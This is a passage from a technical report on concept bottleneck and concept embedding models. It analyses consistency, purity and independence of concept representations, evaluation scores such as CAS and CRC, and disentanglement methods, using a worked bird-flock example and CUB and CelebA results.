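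Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the CEM's embeddings of one concept across different CUB images, then repeated this for six more concepts chosen at random. The embeddings often differed considerably from image to image. The team also used the same measure to compare the embeddings for each CUB test image with those for its TravelingBirds counterpart. The embeddings shifted even though only the background had changed.

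The background test is better evidence of inconsistency because it holds the species and all the bird's attributes fixed. In the comparison across images, everything varies at once, and Cai and colleagues do not specify whether it includes only birds that have the concept. A bird with the concept should have a different embedding from a bird without it.

Even the background test has a weakness, because a CEM's embedding depends on its score as well as its two vectors. Suppose a new background lowers the first bird's "black head" score from 0.8 to 0.5 but leaves the vectors $(2,1)$ and $(0,3)$ unchanged. The mixture moves from $(1.6, 1.4)$ to $(1, 2)$, and the cosine between them is 0.93. This shift reflects lower confidence about the head, while the meaning of "present" stays the same. Comparing only the "present" vectors would separate changes in meaning from changes in confidence. Cai and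 colleagues plot distributions without reporting averages, so the size of the shift is hard to state.

### Scores based on clusters

The concept alignment score (CAS), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced with the CEM, generalizes concept accuracy to vectors. It checks whether images with similar representations of a concept also have the same label for it:

1. For concept $i$, group the test images into $\rho$ clusters by their representations $\hat c_i$. The clustering method is k-medoids, which builds each cluster around one of its own members.
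2. Measure how much the cluster assignment $\Pi_i$ reveals about the true label, using the homogeneity $h_i(\rho) = 1 - H(c_i \mid \Pi_i)/H(c_i)$. It is 1 if every cluster contains only images with the concept or only images without it.
3. Average over all concepts and over a range $R$ of cluster counts (2, 52, 102 and so on):

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{\rho \in R}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i(\rho).$$

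The CAS therefore tests whether the representation determines the concept's value. Consistency requires the reverse, that the concept's value determines the representation. The leaky head score is inconsistent but has a perfect CAS, because its values of 0.97, 0.88 and 0.03 form clusters that each contain only black heads or only other heads. The CAS also does not penalize a CEM that places every species in its own corner of the "white wings" space, provided that no cluster mixes white-winged birds with others.

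On CUB, the score can even reward information about the species, since clusters that follow species are homogeneous for every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' results, in per cent, include a network that never saw a concept label:

| CAS | CUB | CelebA, 6 of 8 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| No concept supervision | 82.1 | 71.7 |
| CBM with hard values | 81.2 | 74.5 |
| CBM with probabilities | 80.8 | 75.6 |
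| Hybrid CBM | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| CEM | 86.1 | 79.5 |

On CUB, the network without concepts did at least as well as both scalar CBMs, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that some CUB concepts occur only in particular species. On CelebA, where they chose balanced attributes, the same network came last. A high CAS on CUB is therefore weak evidence that a concept keeps its meaning across species. Impure concepts can also have a high CAS. Cai and colleagues' model, RECEM, had a better CAS than the CEM on CUB but a worse oracle impurity score.

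Concept Representation Cohesiveness (CRC), from De Santis and colleagues, comes closer to consistency because it penalizes spread within a group. It is a silhouette score, which compares distances within groups to distances between them. For each concept, it splits the images into those the model predicts to have the concept and those it does not. Let $a^+$ be the average distance between two embeddings in the "present" group, and $b^+$ the average distance from an embedding in that group to one in the "absent" group. With $a^-$ and $b^-$ defined likewise for the "absent" group, the score for concept $i$ is

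$$s_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{b^+ - a^+}{\max(a^+, b^+)} + \frac{b^- - a^-}{\max(a^-, b^-)}\right),$$

and the CRC is the average of $s_i$ over concepts. A value of 1 means that each group has collapsed to a single point.

The CRC and the CAS can rank models differently. On De Santis and colleagues' version of CelebA, the CEM had a CRC of 0.32 and the scalar CBMs about 0.73, whereas the CEM had the highest CAS in the table above. Part of the CRC gap arises because splitting a single number at 0.5 always gives two groups that do not overlap.

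Since the CRC uses the model's own predictions, it cannot detect wrong answers. A model could also raise its CRC by moving the two groups further apart without reducing the variation inside either. Small variation barely affects the CRC, which is 0.98 for the leaky head score.

### When variation is a change of meaning

Whether a difference between two vectors is a fault depends partly on what the concept means. CUB describes beak length relative to the head, with concepts such as "shorter than head" (an example given in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, 2023). A hummingbird and a pelican both have a "long beak" in this sense, because their beaks are longer than their heads, even though the pelican's beak is many times longer than the hummingbird's. The network has to consider the size of the head to decide this. Consistency allows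 context to help determine the concept's value, and only requires the network to represent that value in the same way for both birds.

Two shades of red are harder. A scarlet breast and a brick-red breast both count as "red breast", and the shade is neither the background nor another labelled concept. Under the strict definition it still belongs to the context, so the two birds must have identical vectors. A more tolerant definition would treat the feature's own appearance $d_i$, here the exact shade, as legitimate detail:

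$$I(\hat c_i; Z_i \mid c_i, d_i) = 0.$$

The vector may now vary with the shade of the breast, but two breasts of the same shade must have the same vector whatever the species or background.

De Santis and colleagues support allowing such detail, writing that each point in the embedding space should represent a different instance of the concept, although their CRC penalizes distance between those instances. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also consider the species clusters within "has white wings" meaningful. They trained a CEM on only 28 of the 112 CUB concepts, then used its embeddings to predict the other 84 with a simple linear classifier. The classifier was right 94.3 per cent of the time, against 91.8 per cent for a hybrid CBM. They take this as a sign that the embeddings are interpretable.

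The same result could count against the CEM. If the embeddings of 28 concepts can be used to predict 84 others, they may contain a good deal of context. How much is unclear without a comparison with the 28 true labels, which would also predict many of the others because CUB's concepts are correlated.

The argument for the strict definition is based on what a person can see and change. Someone using a CEM sees one score for "red breast" and can set it to 1, but cannot inspect or correct the shade. If the label predictor uses the shade to identify the species, the same correction affects the predictions for two birds differently, and the person cannot tell why. Cai and colleagues therefore want the representation of a present concept to depend little on context.

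The tolerant definition is reasonable when the extra detail concerns the named feature. This is hard to verify on CUB, which has no labels for exact shades. Birds of one species share a shade of red, but they also share a body shape and a habitat, so clusters by species could reflect the shade or these other traits. Changing only the background can distinguish the two explanations, because the breast stays the same. If a "present" vector moves in this test, it violates both definitions, but variation between species is not enough to show this.

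### Whether predictors use the right part of the image

A vector can also be identical in every image and track the wrong feature. Suppose a network predicts tail colour from head colour, in a dataset where the two always match. Its "black tail" vector is the same for every black-tailed bird, so it satisfies the definition and gets perfect scores on all the measures above. The error appears only when the network is given a bird with a black head and a white tail. Consistency is always relative to a set of images, and if a cue coincides with the concept throughout that set, statistics on the representations cannot reveal it. To detect it, one has to find out which part of the image drives the prediction.

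In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined concept predictions with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output. On CUB images where the models had predicted the concept correctly, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg under several saliency methods. This happened with independent as well as joint training. The label loss cannot be the only cause, because it never reaches the encoder of an independently trained CBM.

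*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* also uses saliency maps and contains similar cases. The maps often highlighted the bird's eye, and concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps. A dagger-shaped bill was one of the few concepts whose map matched the named part. However, these are individual examples, and Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

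Later tests are more systematic. Saralajew and colleagues summarize three of them:

- Huang and colleagues checked whether the peak of each concept's map fell near the right body part, using the part locations marked in CUB. Most concepts of standard CBMs failed with all eight of the image networks they tried.
- Raman and colleagues masked parts of the image. Concept accuracy for CEMs and a probabilistic variant changed by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether they hid the relevant region or an irrelevant one.
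- Jeon and colleagues deleted the concept's region for CBMs trained without human concept labels. The concept scores kept 87 to 90 per cent of their value.

Masking gives stronger evidence than saliency maps here. If a "leg colour" score stays the same after the leg is masked, the unnatural grey patch can hardly be the reason, though it might explain a change in the score. Saralajew and colleagues also found that hiding the supporting part barely affected a CEM's concept scores.

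They also restricted a network so that it computed each concept score from one small patch of the image. A separate classifier could predict the species with 72 per cent accuracy from a standard network's concept scores, but with only 43 per cent accuracy from the restricted network's scores. Classifiers given the crowdworkers' annotations for each photograph reached about 37 per cent. Much of the information about species in ordinary concept scores therefore comes from outside any single patch. Even the restricted network often used patches of the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail.

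The species-level labels are a likely cause, since a network can fit the label for a hidden leg only by using other evidence. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns against concluding from such datasets that CBMs cannot use the right features, and calls for tests on data whose concept labels describe individual images.

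## Why independence and constant meaning conflict when concepts are correlated

The perfect model of the 100-bird flock is consistent but fails the test for independence, because its head score carries 0.28 bits of information about the back. In any model, when two concepts are correlated, a representation of one cannot at once be independent of the other, keep a constant meaning and carry information about its own concept. Cai and colleagues came close to this point. They objected to methods that push concepts towards independence because real concepts are often correlated, and they aimed for constant meaning instead.

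### The proof

Let $A$ be the value of "black head" and $B$ the value of "black back", each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Let $r$ be the representation of "black back", which may be a number or a vector. The argument has three premises:

1. **Correlation:** black backs are more common, or less common, among black-headed birds than among others. With $q_a = P(B{=}1 \mid A{=}a)$, this means $q_1 \neq q_0$.
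2. **Independence:** $r$ has the same distribution whatever the head colour, so $P(r \mid A{=}1) = P(r \mid A{=}0)$.
3. **Consistency:** once the back colour is fixed, the head colour makes no difference to $r$, so $P(r \mid a, b) = P(r \mid b)$.

The proof takes three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(r\mid a) &= \sum_{b} P(r\mid a,b)\,P(b\mid a) = \sum_{b} P(r\mid b)\,P(b\mid a),\\
P(r\mid A{=}1) - P(r\mid A{=}0) &= (q_1-q_0)\,\big[P(r\mid B{=}1) - P(r\mid B{=}0)\big],\\
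P(r\mid B{=}1) &= P(r\mid B{=}0).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the birds by back colour and applies consistency. The second line subtracts the result for other heads from the result for black heads. Independence makes the left side zero, and correlation makes $q_1 - q_0$ nonzero, so the bracket must be zero. The representation of "black back" therefore has the same distribution for black backs as for all others, and carries no information about whether the back is black.

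The second line also applies to models that are only close to independence. In the flock, $q_1 - q_0 = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If a consistent score is "present" for 90 per cent of black backs and 10 per cent of other backs, its rate of "present" differs by 80 percentage points between the two kinds of back, and so by $0.6 \times 80 = 48$ points between the two kinds of head. To reduce the gap between heads to 10 points, a designer would have to accept a gap of 17 points between backs, and the score would be right for only 58 per cent of birds. With a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.6, even a perfect score would differ by only 10 points between heads. The conflict therefore grows from mild to severe as the correlation between concepts strengthens.

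The proof works only when $B$ has two values. Suppose backs are black, brown or white, in proportions of 60, 20 and 20 per cent among black-headed birds and 20, 40 and 40 per cent among the rest. A representation could report brown and white backs correctly and label each black back "brown" or "white" by a coin toss. It would output "brown" for half of the birds in each group, so it would be independent of the head. It would also be consistent, and it would still separate brown from white. Concept labels in CUB and CelebA are binary, so this exception does not apply to them.

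Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove a related result that does not assume consistency. If two attributes are correlated and their representations are independent of each other, at least one representation must fail to determine its own attribute. A shorter proof than theirs is that if each representation determined its attribute, the two representations would share at least as much information as the attributes do, so they could not be independent. This result still allows an independent representation to carry part of the information about its attribute, but requiring consistency as well rules that out.

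The three-premise argument has a direct parallel in the study of fair decisions. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) consider a score, a sensitive attribute such as gender, and the true outcome that the score should predict. Independence means that the score is unrelated to the attribute, and separation means that it is unrelated to the attribute among people with the same outcome. If the outcome is binary and related to the attribute, only a score that is useless for predicting the outcome can satisfy both. *The Fairness Field Guide* credits them with establishing that many fairness criteria cannot all hold at once. Separation becomes consistency if the outcome is "black back" and the attribute is "black head", though this application to concept representations is this report's own extension.

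Fairness research also shows that decisions can be independent of group membership and still be less accurate for one group. For example, a company can hire the same share of applicants from two groups while selecting carefully from one and carelessly from the other. Similarly, a concept score can be independent of a second concept but less accurate when that second concept is present.

### What independence costs in the flock

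Suppose the "black head" score stays exact for the flock, and the model must give a yes-or-no answer for "black back" that is independent of it. The share of yes answers must then be the same among the 50 black-headed birds as among the other 50. If that share is 50 per cent, which is the true rate of black backs in the whole flock, the model has 25 yes answers to place in each group. The most accurate way to place them is:

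| Answer for "black back" | Both black (40) | Only head black (10) | Only back black (10) | Neither (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| No | 15 | 10 | 0 | 25 |

The model is right for $25 + 10 + 10 + 25 = 70$ birds. It recognises 62.5 per cent of the black backs on black-headed birds and 100 per cent of those on other birds. A yes is always correct for a black-headed bird, but it is correct for only 10 of the 25 other birds that receive one. Readers therefore have to look at the bird's head to know what the answer means.

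No other share of yes answers gives an accuracy above 70 per cent. Any share from 20 to 80 per cent can reach that figure, and shares outside the range fall below it. At 80 per cent, the model can recognise every black back in both groups, but the inconsistency then moves to the birds without black backs: the model reports a black back for 30 of the 40 birds with neither feature and for none of the birds with only a black head. If the model also had to be consistent, its accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, no better than coin tosses.

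However, a model can make its concept scores independent without losing information. It could replace "black back" with the code "back matches head", which is independent of the head because 40 of the 50 birds in each head group match. On its own, the code gives no information about back colour, since it is "match" for 80 per cent of birds with black backs and 80 per cent of the others. Combined with the head score, it determines every bird's back colour, so a label predictor that receives both can be as accurate as before.

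The problem appears when a person intervenes. Suppose the model wrongly scores a black head as absent and correctly judges that the back is not black, so it represents the back as "match". If a person corrects the head to "present", "match" now implies a black back, although nobody changed the back concept.

### Why consistency implies purity

A consistent representation of "black back" is always pure: it never carries more information about the head than the true back label does. To prove it, split the information that $r$ and $B$ together hold about $A$ in two ways:

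$$I(A; r, B) = I(A;B) + I(A;r \mid B) = I(A;r) + I(A;B \mid r).$$

Consistency makes $I(A; r \mid B)$ zero, and $I(A; B \mid r)$ cannot be negative. It follows that

$$I(r;A) \le I(B;A),$$

which is the definition of purity. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing a signal cannot add information to it.

The two sides are equal when $r$ determines the back colour. A perfect, consistent score for "black back" therefore carries the full 0.28 bits about the head. The consistent score with 90 per cent accuracy carries 0.17 bits, because its errors weaken its relation to the head. A consistent model can reduce this information only by becoming less accurate about the back.

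Purity is therefore a better target than independence when concepts are correlated. In the hard CBMs that Parisini and colleagues evaluated, interconcept leakage stayed close to zero even where the true concepts were strongly related, but a measure of independence would have penalised the models in those cases.

### Correlations that may not last

The conflict exists only where the concepts are correlated, and a correlation in the training images may be an accident of how people collected them. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height. These are correlated, partly because age and sex affect both, but people can easily imagine a tall person with small feet. A model that merges the two into a single "size" will do badly if it is later used on people from another age group.

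Suppose the flock changes so that each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the birds. A consistent back score becomes independent of the head without retraining, because $q_1$ now equals $q_0$. If the score that was independent in the old flock keeps its answer rates for each combination, it now depends on the head: it is "yes" for 31 per cent of black-headed birds and 69 per cent of the others. Training for independence on correlated data can therefore produce dependence when the correlation disappears, whereas a consistent representation works in both flocks.

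Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 variational autoencoders without labels. These networks compress an image into a few numbers, usually assumed to be independent, and reconstruct the image from them. In some of the datasets, two factors were artificially correlated, such as an object's size and the angle of view. Of 180 models trained on a dataset where size and angle were strongly correlated, even the one with the best DCI disentanglement score mixed these factors in two of its numbers.

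Träuble and colleagues also prove, under certain mathematical assumptions, that a model with independent numbers can match correlated data perfectly only if those numbers are entangled. In the flock example, one fair coin can decide whether the head is black, and a second, independent coin can make the back match the head 80 per cent of the time. This reproduces the flock exactly. Independent coins for head and back cannot, because they would produce as many black-headed birds without a black back as with one. Assuming independence therefore favours "back matches head" over "black back". Träuble and colleagues resolved the mixing with a small number of labels after training, or with pairs of images that differ in only a few factors.

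Labels alone are not enough, however, if the training objective still demands independence. Funke and colleagues compared three objectives for models with fully labelled attributes. One only rewards accurate predictions. Another also penalises any mutual information between the representations $z_1$ and $z_2$ of two attributes. The last conditions on the true attributes $s_1$ and $s_2$, and aims for

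$$I(z_1;z_2\mid s_1)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(z_1;z_2\mid s_2)=0.$$

For the flock, this means the head and back representations must be independent among birds with black backs, among birds without them, and within each head group. If the head representation determines the head colour, the condition makes the back representation consistent with respect to the head. It does not guarantee consistency with respect to the background, because the back representation could encode the background as long as the head representation does not.

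To train for this condition, Funke and colleagues take images that share a value for one attribute, such as those with black backs, and swap the representations of the other attributes among them. A second network learns to tell these artificial combinations from real ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The unconditional version makes the swaps across all images.

They first tested the objectives on a linear regression problem with two noisy quantities, whose correlation was 0.8 in training and zero in the test. The plain model explained 91.9 per cent of the variance in training and 87.6 per cent in the test. The model trained for unconditional independence explained 69.8 and 65.0 per cent, and the one trained for conditional independence explained 90.9 per cent in both.

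They then used CelebA faces, resampled so that most men in the training set smile and most women do not, with a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions for each combination, on new faces with the same correlation:

| Wrong predictions (%) | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 4 | 5 | 33 | 49 |
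| Unconditional independence | 24 | 28 | 11 | 26 |
| Conditional independence | 9 | 9 | 19 | 25 |

Unconditional independence moved errors from the rare combinations to the common ones, clearly for women but barely for men. The flock example shows why, since all 30 errors in its table fall on birds with both features or neither. If each combination counts equally, the average error is about 23 per cent for the plain model, 22 per cent for unconditional independence and 16 per cent for the conditional version. Unconditional independence would therefore barely reduce the error even on an evenly mixed set of faces.

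Funke and colleagues note that conditioning requires knowing in advance which correlations the model should not use. It also takes more computation as the number of attributes grows, which matters for a dataset like CUB. Their swapping method works only for attributes with discrete values.

### When the context is useful evidence

Consistency is also open to challenge, because context can help when an image is unclear. If a branch hides a bird's back, its head colour is the best evidence available. In the flock, guessing the back from the head is right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a guess that ignores the head. The plain regression model used this correlation to make up for noise, so it did slightly better than the conditional model in training and worse once the correlation had gone. Parisini and colleagues likewise suggest that information about other concepts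 can help a model correct its own errors when it predicts some concepts poorly.

A designer could let the head affect the model's confidence about the back while keeping the vectors for "present" and "absent" constant. In a CEM, the score for a hidden back might be 0.8 under a black head and 0.2 otherwise, with the same two vectors in every image. This design still violates the strict definition of consistency, because two birds with equally black but hidden backs get different mixtures of the vectors if their heads differ. The difference disappears when a person supplies the correct value. The design does not bring the model closer to independence, because the back score depends on the head even more than the true label does.

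### Asking for less than independence

Designers can also weaken the demand for independence. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, replace it with a condition on which combinations are possible. The support $\mathcal S$ of a distribution is the set of values that can occur, and it factorises when

$$\mathcal S(p(z_1,\dots,z_k)) = \mathcal S(p(z_1)) \times \dots \times \mathcal S(p(z_k)).$$

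Factorised support means that if two values can each occur, they can also occur together, however rarely. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible. The perfect model of the flock meets this condition because all four combinations of head and back occur, though not equally often. Factorised support is therefore compatible with both consistency and correlated concepts. Roth and colleagues credit Wang and Jordan with separately deriving the same principle in 2021 from a causal definition of disentanglement.

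They turn the condition into a training penalty for each pair of representations. They list every combination of the pair's observed values and measure the distance from each combination to the nearest real image. The largest distance is the penalty for that pair. With exact scores for the flock, the penalty is zero. Without the ten birds that have only a black back, the combination $(0,1)$ would lie at a distance of 1 from the nearest bird.

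Working with pairs is necessary because no dataset contains every combination of many concepts. CUB's 112 concepts have $2^{112}$ conceivable combinations. The encoder must also reconstruct the image, or it could bring the penalty to zero by mapping all images to the same point.

Across more than 20,000 models, the penalty improved the DCI disentanglement score by up to 61 per cent over standard methods that assume independence. Those models were autoencoders without concept labels, so the result supports the criterion but does not show how it would perform in a concept bottleneck.

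Factorised support has two weaknesses for labelled concepts. Some combinations are impossible, such as a beak that is both longer and shorter than the head, so exact scores for those two concepts can never satisfy the condition. The penalty can also miss small leaks. With the leaky head score from the flock, a score of 0.97 never occurs with a back that is not black, so the support does not factorise. But the nearest real bird to this missing combination has a score of 0.88, only 0.09 away, so the penalty is small.

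### Orthogonal directions

Designers who want separate concepts can ask for orthogonality instead of independence. Orthogonality does not conflict with consistency, and because it is a property of angles, it does not depend on how often concepts occur together. Cai and colleagues' objection that real concepts are correlated is therefore a good argument against independence, but not against orthogonality. Orthogonality does not guarantee consistency, though, since two vectors can stay perpendicular while both turn as the background changes.

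The two properties may be more closely connected. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, derive orthogonality from what a model needs in order to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations. They keep the image encoder fixed and train linear classifiers on its output, one per concept, using only some of the combinations. They make no assumption about how often the combinations occur, and require three things:

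- **Divisibility:** the classifiers must be able to represent every combination of concept values.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any valid subset of combinations must be right on all of them.
- **Stability:** training on a different valid subset must not change the predicted probabilities.

For binary concepts and standard training, they prove that each image's representation must then be a sum of one vector per concept, $z = \sum_i u_{i,c_i}$. The change in the representation when one concept goes from "absent" to "present" must also be at right angles to the change for any other concept.

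The proof uses the fact that this kind of training moves a classifier towards the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. Stability then implies that every training point lies at the edge of the gap, so changing the other concepts does not affect a prediction. This invariance closely resembles consistency, but the proof derives it rather than assuming it. It follows that each concept shifts the representation by a fixed amount, and that these shifts are orthogonal.

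When concept directions are not at right angles, a classifier can mistake one concept for another. In a small example, a black head adds $(1,0)$ to a bird's representation and a black back adds $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. A "black head" classifier is trained on birds with neither feature, at $(0,0)$, birds with only a black head, at $(1,0)$, and birds with both, at $(1.6,\ 0.8)$. The boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes is the line where the first coordinate is 0.5. Birds with only a black back, which were missing from the training set, sit on the wrong side of this line at $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, so the classifier labels them as having black heads. If a black back had added $(0,1)$ instead, the classifier would have labeled these birds correctly.

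Existing image models only partly have this additive structure. Uselis and colleagues examined the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of large pretrained image encoders on three datasets with controlled combinations of concepts. Sums of one vector per concept explained about 40 to 60 per cent of the relevant variation, compared with 12 to 42 per cent in a random baseline. The average cosine between the directions of different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder. Models closer to the additive structure also recognised concepts more accurately in unseen combinations, but this correlation does not show that the structure caused the improvement. The theorem applies to a fixed encoder with retrained classifiers, whereas the encoder of a CBM or CEM is usually trained on a single dataset. Uselis and colleagues do not establish how much this difference matters.

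## Methods that remove or model the dependence between concepts

A designer whose concepts are correlated can either train the model to separate its representations of concepts such as "black head" and "black back", or leave the correlation in place and record it outside the individual concepts, for example in a matrix that a person can inspect. The removal methods below aim for representations that are at right angles or have zero correlation, rather than full independence. Cai and colleagues reject full independence for their own model, RECEM, and the proof above rules it out for constant, informative representations of correlated binary concepts.

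### The concept orthogonal loss

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, propose the concept orthogonal loss (COL), which designers can add to any concept-based model. Their model, coop-CBM, has a shared last layer that feeds two outputs, one that predicts the concepts and one that predicts the label directly. The direct label prediction only helps train the shared layer, since the final label still comes from the concepts.

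COL acts on the activations $q$ of this shared layer. For every pair of images $i, j$ in a training batch and every concept $a$, it adds the cosine of the angle between $q_i$ and $q_j$ to one of two sums:

$$d_1 = \sum_{a}\ \sum_{i,j:\ c_i^a = c_j^a} \frac{q_i^\top q_j}{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert q_j\rVert}, \qquad d_2 = \sum_{a}\ \sum_{i,j:\ c_i^a \neq c_j^a} \frac{q_i^\top q_j}{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert q_j\rVert}, \qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{COL}} = (1-d_1) + \lambda\,|d_2|.$$

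Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou aim for images with the same value for a concept to have similar activations, and for images with different values to have orthogonal ones. They expect this to separate the concepts from one another.

Adding COL to coop-CBM raised label accuracy from 83.6 to 84.1 per cent on CUB, from 96.6 to 97.0 on AwA2 and from 53.4 to 54.2 on TIL, a dataset for classifying cancer cells. The gain on TIL is smaller than the reported uncertainty. Concept accuracy on CUB improved more, from 93.2 to 96.4 per cent for a jointly trained CBM, from 94.8 to 97.0 for a CEM and from 93.9 to 97.3 for coop-CBM. An independently trained CBM, which started at 96.6, gained only 0.6 points.

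However, no term in the formula compares two concepts. The following calculation is not in Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's paper, but it follows from their loss. Take two images that agree on $s$ of the $K$ concepts. Their cosine appears $s$ times in $d_1$ and $K-s$ times in $d_2$. If the cosines are positive, and leaving normalisation aside, the pair contributes

$$\big[\lambda(K-s) - s\big]\,\cos(q_i, q_j)$$

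to the loss. Training therefore pulls the two images together when $s > \lambda(K-s)$ and pushes them apart when $s$ is smaller.

COL groups images by their overall attribute profile. With $\lambda = 1$ and CUB's 112 concepts, it pulls together images of any two birds that agree on at least 57 attributes. If a black-headed bird and a white-headed bird agree on 100 attributes, COL pulls their images together strongly, regardless of which 12 attributes they disagree on.

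Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou want $d_1$ to approach 1, so they may intend averages instead of sums. With averages and $\lambda = 1$, two images attract each other when they agree on more concepts than the average pair in the batch. This changes the threshold, but the images still group by profile.

The loss builds on work by Ranasinghe and colleagues, who separated classes in this way. Each image has only one class, so two images either share it or they don't. With 112 labels per image, most pairs share some labels and differ on others, so the single cosine between two images cannot be both 1 for the labels they share and 0 for the labels they don't.

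This reading can explain the higher accuracy. All CUB photographs of a species have identical concept labels, so the strongest attraction is between birds of the same species. Grouping birds by species makes both the species and its CUB attributes easier to predict. But it could also make the "black head" score less pure by adding information about the rest of the bird.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tested for leakage by rounding concept scores to 0 or 1. Rounding only at test time lowered the CUB accuracy of coop-CBM with COL by 0.1 points, and rounding during training lowered it by 0.9 points. The label predictor therefore makes little use of fine differences between scores. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou leave better measures of leakage to future work, so it remains open whether COL makes concepts purer. They also suggest working out which concepts should be orthogonal, but this would need a loss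 with a separate term for each pair of concepts.

### Whitening

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), Chen, Bei and Rudin separate concepts by replacing a normalisation layer in an image network with one that whitens the activations. This layer subtracts the activations' averages and transforms them so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated across the training images. It then rotates the axes so that each labelled concept lies as closely as possible along its own axis, which keeps the activations uncorrelated.

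The flock of 100 birds shows what this does to correlated concepts. Suppose a layer holds only the two labels, with $h = 1$ for a black head and $-1$ for any other head, and $b$ defined likewise for the back. Their correlation is 0.6. Whitening, followed by the rotation that best matches the axes to the two concepts, gives

$$z_{\text{head}} = 1.19\,h - 0.40\,b, \qquad z_{\text{back}} = 1.19\,b - 0.40\,h.$$

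These two values have a correlation of zero, and the sign of $z_{\text{head}}$ still gives the right head colour for every bird. But $z_{\text{head}}$ now also depends on back colour. For birds with a black head, it is 0.79 if the back is black and 1.58 if it is not. For birds without a black head, it is $-1.58$ if the back is black and $-0.79$ if it is not.

The head value therefore identifies the back colour of every bird and carries a full bit of information about the back, whereas the true head label carries only 0.28 bits. In this example, making the axes uncorrelated removes both their purity and their constant meaning. The effect may be weaker in real layers, which have many more dimensions, but zero correlation alone is not evidence that two concept axes are separate.

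### Orthogonal concept directions

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* adjusts the directions that represent concepts without changing the trained network. Each direction, called a concept activation vector (CAV), points from the activations of images without the concept towards those of images with it. In CelebA, "beard" and "necktie" often occur together in images of men, so their CAVs point in similar directions when trained separately.

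This can happen even if the network itself encodes the concepts in orthogonal directions. Suppose it encodes the flock's head colour along $(1,0)$ and back colour along $(0,1)$, again with values of $1$ and $-1$. Black-headed birds also differ from the others in back colour on average, so the vector for "black head" is $(1, 0.6)$. Similarly, the vector for "black back" is $(0.6, 1)$. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.88.

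To correct this, the method trains all the vectors together with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2.$$

The first term makes each vector fit its own concept. The vectors are the rows of $C$, so $CC^\top$ holds the cosines between them, and the penalty is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other. A designer can also give a larger weight to chosen pairs, such as "beard" and "necktie".

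Making concept vectors orthogonal can reduce how well each one detects its concept, which *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* measures with the AUC. In most experiments on CelebA and synthetic birds, the average AUC first rose and then settled slightly below its peak, while the vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal. The effect differed between concepts. In one network trained on CelebA, the AUC fell most for "Young", rose most for "Pale Skin" and hardly changed for "Black Hair".

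When the penalty weight $\alpha$ was between 0.0001 and 1, the CelebA vectors could become orthogonal, and the average AUC was slightly higher than without the penalty. At much larger values, the AUC dropped sharply because the vectors, though orthogonal, no longer pointed towards their concepts.

The flock example suggests why orthogonalisation helps some concepts and hurts others. If two vectors overlap only because their concepts occur together, orthogonalising them can recover the network's axes from vectors such as $(1, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 1)$. But if the network encodes the two concepts along overlapping directions, orthogonal vectors cannot match both directions.

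The benefit of orthogonal directions is clearest when someone edits an image or a model. Moving a face along the ordinary "necktie" direction in an image generator also added a moustache and glasses. The orthogonal direction added the necktie with much less effect on other features. These results are individual images, but a second experiment measured accuracy. The researchers trained a network to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40 per cent of the blond faces and 0.5 per cent of the others. A white box often appeared alongside the timestamp. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp direction from the activations considerably reduced accuracy on clean images, whereas subtracting the orthogonal one gave good accuracy on both clean and timestamped images.

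Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that forcing concepts to be orthogonal fixes only one of the problems caused by scoring each concept in isolation. They tested linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a layer's activations, on simulated images. Concepts with no influence on the model received importance scores 8 to 12 times higher when their correlation with an influential concept was 0.6 than when it was 0.

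Their alternative estimates how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the label. With this method, the same increase in correlation raised the importance of irrelevant concepts by a factor of at most 1.2. When two concepts explain the same variation, the method assigns it to the concept that contributes more. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convention, because the data cannot show which concept the shared variation belongs to.

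### Stochastic concept bottleneck models

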